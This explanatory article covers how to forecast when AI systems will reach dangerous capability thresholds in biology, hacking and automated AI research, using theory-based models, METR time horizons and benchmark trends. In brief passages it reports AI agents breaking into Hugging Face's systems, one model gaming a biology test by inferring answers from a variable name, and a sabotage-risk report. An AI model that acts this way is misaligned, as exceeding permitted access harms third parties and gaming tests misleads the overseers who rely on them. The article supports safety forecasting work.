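# Combining Theory-Based and Data-Driven Models to Forecast Dangerous AI Capabilities

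## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of model

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. Forecasters can reason from what a capability requires, such as the amount of computation or the kind of training data (a theory-based model), or extrapolate from measured performance (a data-driven model). The two approaches often give different dates, so a forecaster who uses both needs a way to combine them.

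Forecasts usually target a dangerous capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. For biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. For hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies a "Critical" level to a model that can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks with no person guiding it. For AI research, Anthropic's threshold would be met if, among other possibilities, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The research organisation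 GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such company policies have also shaped legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

Most published AI forecasts are about a broader target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, and when it later spreads into products and changes society. The later stages may be early enough for an economist studying wages, but people responsible for safeguards need to forecast the first, because a thief or a malfunctioning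 model can do damage before any product launch.

### Why anyone needs a date in advance

Safeguards take time to build, and developers may have very little time left once they see test results. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that after evaluations in the previous few days it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt to some training, a hold on the company's largest planned training run, and many workloads still waiting for secure environments. The new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met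 the threshold, having delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks.

A missing forecast does not explain all of that delay, because the training halt also followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, there were days of warning for work that took weeks, and some safeguards will take much longer. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans "moonshot" security projects to find ways of protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers in the world. Work like that would need to start well before an evaluation comes back positive. The research threshold may also be the most pressing of the three. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes November 2026 evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic and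 OpenAI, and notes that some people expect AI to train its own successors autonomously as early as the summer of 2027.

### Two kinds of model

A theory-based model derives a forecast from a claim about causes or requirements. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts a simple and famous example from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. He combined this with Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computer chips to double in power at regular intervals, to forecast human-level AI in 2029. If machines now perform C operations per second, the task needs R, and computing power doubles every d years, then machines will meet the requirement in d × log₂(R/C) years. The theoretical part is the claim that the task needs R operations per second and that having them is enough.

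A data-driven model forecasts by fitting a trend to past measurements and extending it, with few claims about causes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that in December 2025 METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model. Three more doublings would bring it to about forty hours, a full working week. At seven months each, that would take about 21 months, until autumn 2027; at the faster rate of the latest measurements, it would happen in late 2026 or early 2027. The extrapolation does not explain why the horizon grows. The horizon is also only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the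 capability of concern, because a week of software work is not dangerous in itself.

The two kinds of model differ only in degree, because every trend line assumes a shape for the curve, and the data seldom show which shape is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a time horizon measures one hour in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. A forecaster who assumes steady doubling expects 32 hours in the sixth year, while one who draws a straight line through the last two points expects ten. They have the same measurements but make different assumptions about what drives progress. Steady doubling makes sense if the inputs also keep multiplying. The computation used to train leading models has done so, growing by a factor of four to six a year since 2010 on Sarma and colleagues' figures. If money or electricity ran short, there would be less reason to expect doubling,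 even before any measurement showed a slowdown. Someone forecasting test scores has to choose a shape explicitly, because no score can pass 100% and the forecaster must decide how the curve bends as it nears that limit.

Theoretical arguments also depend on measurement. Moore's law is itself a fitted trend, and Kurzweil's argument produces no date without it. The figure for the brain is also an empirical estimate, and a poor one. Erdil uses 10^15 operations per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's number. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if computing power doubles every two years, the choice between these two estimates moves the date by more than six years. New evidence caused a larger shift in the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system by comparison with the brain and with evolution. The model first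 gave a median date of around 2050 for AI with transformative effects on society. Computing power and the efficiency of training methods then grew faster than Cotra had assumed, and a 2022 revision moved the median to about 2040, according to the textbook chapter *Forecasting*. The revision kept the basic comparison between machines and brains.

In practice, different evidence would change each kind of forecast. A new METR measurement changes the trend line but not Kurzweil's date, which would change if someone showed convincingly that brains need a thousand times more computation than he supposed. Erdil argues that extrapolating trends works better for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, and that estimating requirements works better for tasks it cannot yet do at all. Dangerous capabilities often fall between these cases, because some of their component skills are well measured and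 others are hardly measured at all.

### Three ways of combining them

The most limited use of theory is to choose the inputs of a statistical model. For example, a forecaster who believes that computation drives ability could fit METR's time horizon against the computation used in training instead of the model's release date. The forecaster would still estimate the weight of each input from the data. Using theory to narrow the list of inputs matters when there are few past outcomes, because some of the hundreds of candidate inputs will match those outcomes by chance.

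A hybrid model is a single model in which theory fixes some parts and data fix others. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress is close to this. Its equations contain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, while quantities such as the falling cost of hardware can be based on measured trends. Such models are weakest where neither theory nor data can determine a quantity precisely. Sarma and colleagues observe that in Davidson's model, the rate at which AI takes over research tasks is highly uncertain and dominates the result.

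The remaining option is to keep the models separate and average their forecasts. Forecasters call a set of forecasts of the same quantity an ensemble, and they call combining several probability forecasts by a fixed rule pooling. In an example from *Forecasting*, one method puts major breakthroughs three to four years apart and another puts them one and a half to two years apart. The paper suggests a combined answer of two to three years with a wider margin of error. However, a single middle figure hides the fact that an equal mixture of the two forecasts has two peaks. The mixture's average is near 2.6 years, an interval to which neither method gives much probability.

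### The basic tools

Comparing or averaging forecasts requires a common form, and the natural one is a probability distribution over dates, which assigns a probability to each year and to "never". *Forecasting* reports that Cotra's 2022 revision puts about 15% on transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The median date of 2040 alone doesn't show the 40% left for after 2050 or never.

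A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A forecast is overconfident if its stated range is narrower than its real errors. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

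The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and decisiveness. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. When events are rare, a forecaster can score well without distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. If civil wars begin in two of every hundred cases, a forecaster who gives every country a 2% chance scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0.

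AUC measures that missing skill. It is the chance that a model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With two countries that fell into war and three that did not, there are six such pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. The forecaster who says "2%" everywhere gets 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged but make well-calibrated forecasts half as high as they should be.

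All these scores mean little when calculated on the data used to build the model, since a sufficiently flexible curve can pass through any set of past points. An out-of-sample test scores the model on cases that were not used to build it. For a trend, this is usually a backtest, in which forecasters hide the last two years of measurements, predict them from the earlier ones, and compare the predictions with the real values.

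### How many outcomes each field has

Forecasters of weather, elections and political instability have all had to choose between theory and data, and they could check their forecasts against outcomes. Weather forecasters can use the equations of physics or statistical patterns in past observations. Election forecasters weigh polls against fundamentals, which are slow background factors such as economic growth and whether a party already holds office. Researchers who study political instability can start from theories of why states collapse or pick predictors from large tables of national statistics. The three fields have very different numbers of outcomes. A daily rain forecast for one city yields more than 3,600 results in ten years, and forecasters cover thousands of places. The United States held only twenty presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. Political instability falls in between.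 About 160 countries over fifty years make 8,000 country-years, but a civil war or a collapse of government begins in perhaps 1 or 2% of them.

There is only one history of AI to test forecasts against. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts, and they compare the field to the early days of climate projection. Forecasts about thresholds can be checked against a few outcomes. Astra's designation in September 2026 settles a question that someone could have asked in 2024, and OpenAI had reached the next level down, "High", with a model it deployed that February. Benchmark scores provide many more outcomes, but these are far from independent, because nearly all of them depend on the same chips, the same investment and a handful of companies. If investment had collapsed in 2024, every forecast would probably have been wrong in the same direction. Twenty AI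 benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence about a forecasting method than twenty separate histories would.

AI forecasts can also alter what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues stress. A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a developer that expects to cross a threshold in the spring may slow down, or a rival may speed up, and either would change the date.

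## Turning a dangerous capability into a question that can be settled

Most company thresholds are not ready to be forecast as written. They use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", they seldom include a test, and models have already crossed several of them. The first step is to pick a threshold that models have not yet crossed and turn it into a question with a closing date, a test and someone to judge the result.

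### Which thresholds are still ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish help with known biological weapons from help with new ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, a model would reach the High level if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It would reach the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process with no human involved.

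Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons, CB-2, more precisely. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023, so the spread of newer AI doesn't raise the bar. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

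For AI research, Anthropic would count either the replacement of its research staff or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused. If hardware and algorithms together produce a 9-fold gain in a normal year, they would produce an 81-fold gain in a year at double pace. Anthropic clarified this threshold twice between February and July 2026. In April it specified that it meant the progress of AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown that had other causes. Anyone who forecast the threshold in March was therefore answering a somewhat different question from someone who forecast it after the July change. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

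Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and pairs them with early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one.

Several thresholds no longer need to be forecast. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a level its predecessor had not reached in September, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". On AI research, it found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its staff and that Mythos 5.1 was still well below them.

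| Threshold | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: High (known threats) | Reached |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical (new threats) | Ahead |
| OpenAI, hacking: Critical | Reached, September 2026 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement: High | Reached, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement: Critical (fully automated AI research) | Ahead |
| Anthropic, biology: CB-1 (known weapons) | Reached |
| Anthropic, biology: CB-2 (new weapons) | Ahead, as of Mythos 5.1 |
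| Anthropic, automated AI research | Ahead, as of Mythos 5.1 |

### Ability, test and declaration

The question "When did AI reach the Critical level in hacking?" has at least three answers. One is the point during development when Astra acquired the ability, before anyone had shown it was there. Another is early August 2026, when tests left OpenAI unsure. A third is 1 September, when OpenAI made its declaration.

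Even the date of a test result can be hard to pin down. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used web browser while its experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and adapting the attack took another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, used it to find serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI decided that Astra met its definition, which requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A forecaster who had named Irregular as the judge might well have recorded in the same month that Astra had not yet met it.

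The right date to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. A security team needs to know when a model will first have the dangerous capability. The date when a company declares that a model has reached its threshold is much easier to settle, because the declaration is public, but forecasting it also requires predicting how often the company tests, how cautious it is, and whether it changes the threshold first.

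A declaration can also come before there is proof of the ability. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology "precautionarily" because the model beat the cut-offs on three of four tests, though the company accepts that laboratory studies could still reverse this conclusion. Under this approach, the company applies safeguards once its tests are too easy to show that the model *lacks* the ability. The declaration therefore marks when the tests could no longer rule out the ability, which may be well before the model could help a novice.

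Companies can also act on the same doubt without declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Similarly, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against new weapons for Mythos 5 while judging that the model fell short of CB-2. The post proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on how far AI has eased particular bottlenecks. Until companies adopt similar levels, forecasters should treat "cannot rule it out" as a separate outcome, since in Astra's case OpenAI paused work at that point.

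### Choosing a proxy

Tests for a weapons capability have to use a proxy, because nobody can have volunteers build a weapon. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "measurable" as one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it. For the High level in biology, OpenAI assumes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, and it uses four sets of questions about experiments that have gone wrong or knowledge usually learned in the lab. The cut-offs come from human experts' scores.

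| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The two columns of scores differ because Astra's training makes it refuse some dangerous questions that it might be able to answer. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper bound. Without that adjustment, Astra would pass two of the tests instead of three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions from the score. Scored this way, a pre-release version of Astra got 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test.

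Scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can allow more attempts, supply better tools, give the model longer to work, or use a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model passes. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On one of Irregular's hacking tests, Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% and solved six at least once. With a cut-off of 50%, Sol passes if the measure is the share of challenges solved at least once, but if the measure is the average success rate, only Astra passes, one model generation later.

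OpenAI describes all its scores as lower bounds for this reason. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. So OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

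Many proxies don't last long enough to settle a forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones. In one of the retired tests, some versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a software variable. By November there were more new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) separates evaluations that OpenAI used to assess a level from "additional informational assessments", and only the former are a sensible basis for a question about the level. A general measure such as METR's time horizon has a longer history but is less directly related to the harm.

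Tests that involve people come closer to real misuse but are hard to repeat. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based its CB-2 determination mostly on exercises in which people work with the model and judge its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. If a different group of experts judges these exercises in 2028, the result may change as much because of the new group as because of the model.

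### From a test score to real harm

A high score on virology troubleshooting shows that a model can answer written questions about failed experiments. It doesn't measure uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success over what they could manage with other resources. For a novice to get uplift, the model has to help despite refusals and filters, and the novice has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, carry out the instructions by hand, and complete every other stage of the project. OpenAI designed its safeguards on the assumption that a single leaked answer is rarely enough, because an attacker would probably need tailored help repeatedly.

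Controlled trials can measure some of this by giving a model to one group and withholding it from another. Anthropic ran one in 2025 on plans for acquiring biological weapons. The group without AI scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set its level of concern at a fivefold improvement, or 125%, which no model could have reached unless the scale ran past 100%. The trial tested only written plans, so it left out the laboratory work that OpenAI considers a main bottleneck.

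Forecasting a dangerous ability through a proxy test requires estimating three probabilities: the chance of a pass, the chance of the ability given a pass, and the chance of the ability given a fail. A good trend line helps only with the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a pass by 2028 is 40% likely, and that the ability is 50% likely given a pass and 5% likely given a fail. The overall chance of the ability is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%.

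### A forecast whose condition came true early

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate that link between a test and harm. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe with more than 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. They then estimated the chance again, assuming AI had reached various results.

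The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. They were then asked to suppose that AI matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, which is the virology test in OpenAI's set. The experts' estimate rose to 1.5% and the superforecasters' to 0.7%. The institute also described hypothetical trials in which, among other things, AI helped a tenth of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, the experts put the risk at 2.3% and the superforecasters at 3%. Both groups' estimates were nearly eight times higher than at the start. With the benchmark result, the experts' estimate was five times higher but the superforecasters' was less than twice as high, evidently because the superforecasters saw a written test as a much weaker proxy.

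Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it had probably done so before the study came out. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8%, while the virologists averaged 22.1%. It beat 94% of them on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

Raising the experts' estimate of the annual risk to 1.5% as soon as AI passed the test would be too quick, although their answers imply it when taken literally. Someone who imagines AI passing the test in the 2030s probably also imagines the other technology of that decade, such as more capable agents and more automated laboratories, and some of the extra risk comes from those. AI passed the test in 2025, before that technology had arrived. The study could have separated the effect of the pass from the effect of the other technology by asking about a pass in 2026 and a pass in 2032. The early pass is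 still strong evidence against the experts' sense of timing, and it is a reason to check current scores before writing any condition into a question.

### A checklist, and one threshold rewritten

Before forecasting a threshold:

- Confirm that no model has reached it, and copy the wording from a dated version of the framework.
- Decide whether the question is about the ability, a test result or a declaration, and how to treat "cannot rule it out".
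- Name the test and the cut-off. Check that a model could reach the cut-off and that none has yet.
- Fix the conditions: the version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts, and how to count refusals.
- Set a closing date, and name the judge and the documents the judge will use.
- Decide in advance what happens if the developer retires the test, finds a leak in it or stops publishing results.

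OpenAI's Critical level in biology fails most of these as written, because "highly dangerous" and "help an expert" leave nearly everything to the judge. A version about test results could read: "Will OpenAI publish results before 1 January 2028 showing that one of its models has reached the September 2026 cut-offs on at least three of the four tests OpenAI was using for the Critical level in biology at that time?"

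| Test | Cut-off | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of altered virus shells | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The best published score counts, from any version of the model, including helpful-only versions, run with the tools and data that OpenAI allowed in September 2026. A test counts as passed if OpenAI retires it because models score too high on it, but is excluded if OpenAI retires it because of a leak. If fewer than three usable tests remain, the question is void. The three-out-of-four requirement is a judgment call modelled on the result that led OpenAI to treat Astra as High.

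None of the four tests involves making anything dangerous, and OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary. A forecaster should therefore pair this question with one about the company's judgement: "Before the same date, will OpenAI declare a model Critical in biology, or state that it cannot rule this out?"

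## Extrapolating measured trends

A forecast from data starts with dated scores on the chosen test. The forecaster picks a scale on which progress looks steady, fits a line, extends it to the closing date and adds an error range. The choice of scale matters. Suppose the best score is 12% in the first year, 27% in the second and 50% in the third. The best straight line through these scores reaches an impossible 106% in the sixth year. Forecasters usually avoid this by converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The three scores become roughly −2, −1 and 0, so the line rises by one a year and reaches 3 in the sixth year, which converts back to 95%. The function that converts log-odds back into scores, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the straight line into an S-curve, which rises slowly near 0% and 100% and steeply in between.

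The tests behind company thresholds seldom have enough history for this. Forecasters therefore usually fit trends to broader measures that go back years.

### METR's time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228.

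METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed. These people are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a recent hire or a freelancer. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates success to the human time t:

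P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With a 12-hour horizon and an invented β of 0.6, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

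METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, but they fitted much worse. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined the new estimates with older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days.

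Recent models have become too capable for the tasks to measure them precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

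On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

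### From a day's work to a year's

A forecaster might ask when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The number of doublings needed is log₂(target/start), which from 12 hours is log₂(2,000/12), or 7.4. These would take about 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 30 months if each takes four. A forecaster can repeat the calculation from Astra's working week, taken as 40 hours and dated to September 2026, when OpenAI declared that the model had met its hacking threshold.

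| Start | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | May 2028 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | May 2028 | August 2028 | January 2030 |

The newer measurement does not change the faster forecasts, because the horizon grew between the two measurements at about the pace those forecasts assume. It moves the slowest forecast five months earlier.

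The starting value matters about as much as the doubling time. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 15 months of progress at the four-month rate and about 25 at the seven-month rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The date when models will reach a given task length is therefore more uncertain than the steady slope suggests. The slope could also be wrong if METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

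The meaning of a 2,000-hour horizon is also unclear. Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a project lasting months usually consists of shorter jobs. If every long project could be divided this way, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. But if it works for many projects, AI could do a year's work well before the date in the table.

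### From date to rating to score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways to forecast a model's score on a particular benchmark, which time horizons don't forecast. Each method starts from either the model's release date or the logarithm of the computation used to train it, then predicts the score directly or by first predicting a rating of general ability.

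They tried two ratings. Elo comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. PC-1, short for first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, about 80% of it in earlier work. The two-step method fits a line and then an S-curve:

rating = c × input + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

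The line uses only frontier models, which are those that no earlier model (or, when the input is computation, no model trained with less) had outperformed. The S-curve uses all the models, which gives the second step more data but assumes that ratings and scores are related in the same way for weak and strong models. Elo also has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after a benchmark has saturated, though a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

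For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large misses.

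| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date did better in both two-step methods. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date is a proxy for both better algorithms and more computation. If so, its advantage depends on both continuing to advance at their past pace. The ranking is also uncertain because there were few frontier models to test and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

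For their own forecasts, the researchers used date and Elo, because developers had stopped publishing training computation and nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. They made separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, one model scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% with the simple setup and 87% with the best elicitation.

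Their other two benchmarks are closer to the thresholds for hacking and AI research. With strong elicitation, they expected models to reach 90% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029. They expected models to match experts on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, in the same month, but with a wider range, from August 2025 to May 2033. They had RE-Bench scores for only eight frontier models. They also warned that all these forecasts might be too cautious, because their data mostly predated the spread of reasoning models, which use much more computation to answer.

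### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a longer record by joining many of them together. Their equation gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, the equation allows a comparison through other models tested on both. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, one of the easier benchmarks.

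The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), close to the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Capability rose in a roughly straight line over time even though the fit didn't use dates, which makes the scale a more convincing basis for forecasting. Extending the line gave a score of about 4.4 by October 2028.

When a trend's slope is uncertain, the date it reaches a given level can fall further after the central estimate than before it. A gain of 1.65 units takes three years at the central rate, 2.5 years at the fastest rate in the range and 3.7 years at the slowest. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts also had longer tails toward later dates.

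Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its METR time horizon fairly well. Their conversion is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score converts to 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. A score of 4.4 converts to about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours, which is nearly a working year. October 2028 is also close to the August 2028 date in the table above. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion was built on METR's data. Small errors on the capability scale also become large errors in task length. After three years, the slowest and fastest growth rates in the range give horizons that differ by a factor of eleven. Ho and colleagues forecast 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30, which is consistent with the formula only if a week means 168 hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks would produce an error of a factor of four, or two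 doublings.

The researchers acknowledge that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A model could similarly perform above its overall score in hacking and below it in biology. The equation probably also overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have scored well on them yet. The straight line can also miss a change of pace. If the researchers had extended it from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, the forecast would have been slightly too low.

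### From training loss to task performance

Developers can predict one measure of a model before training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls in a regular way as training grows. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 has the form:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other quantities from smaller models. One of these quantities, E, is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Pimpale and colleagues note that Kaplan and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that such laws hold over many orders of magnitude.

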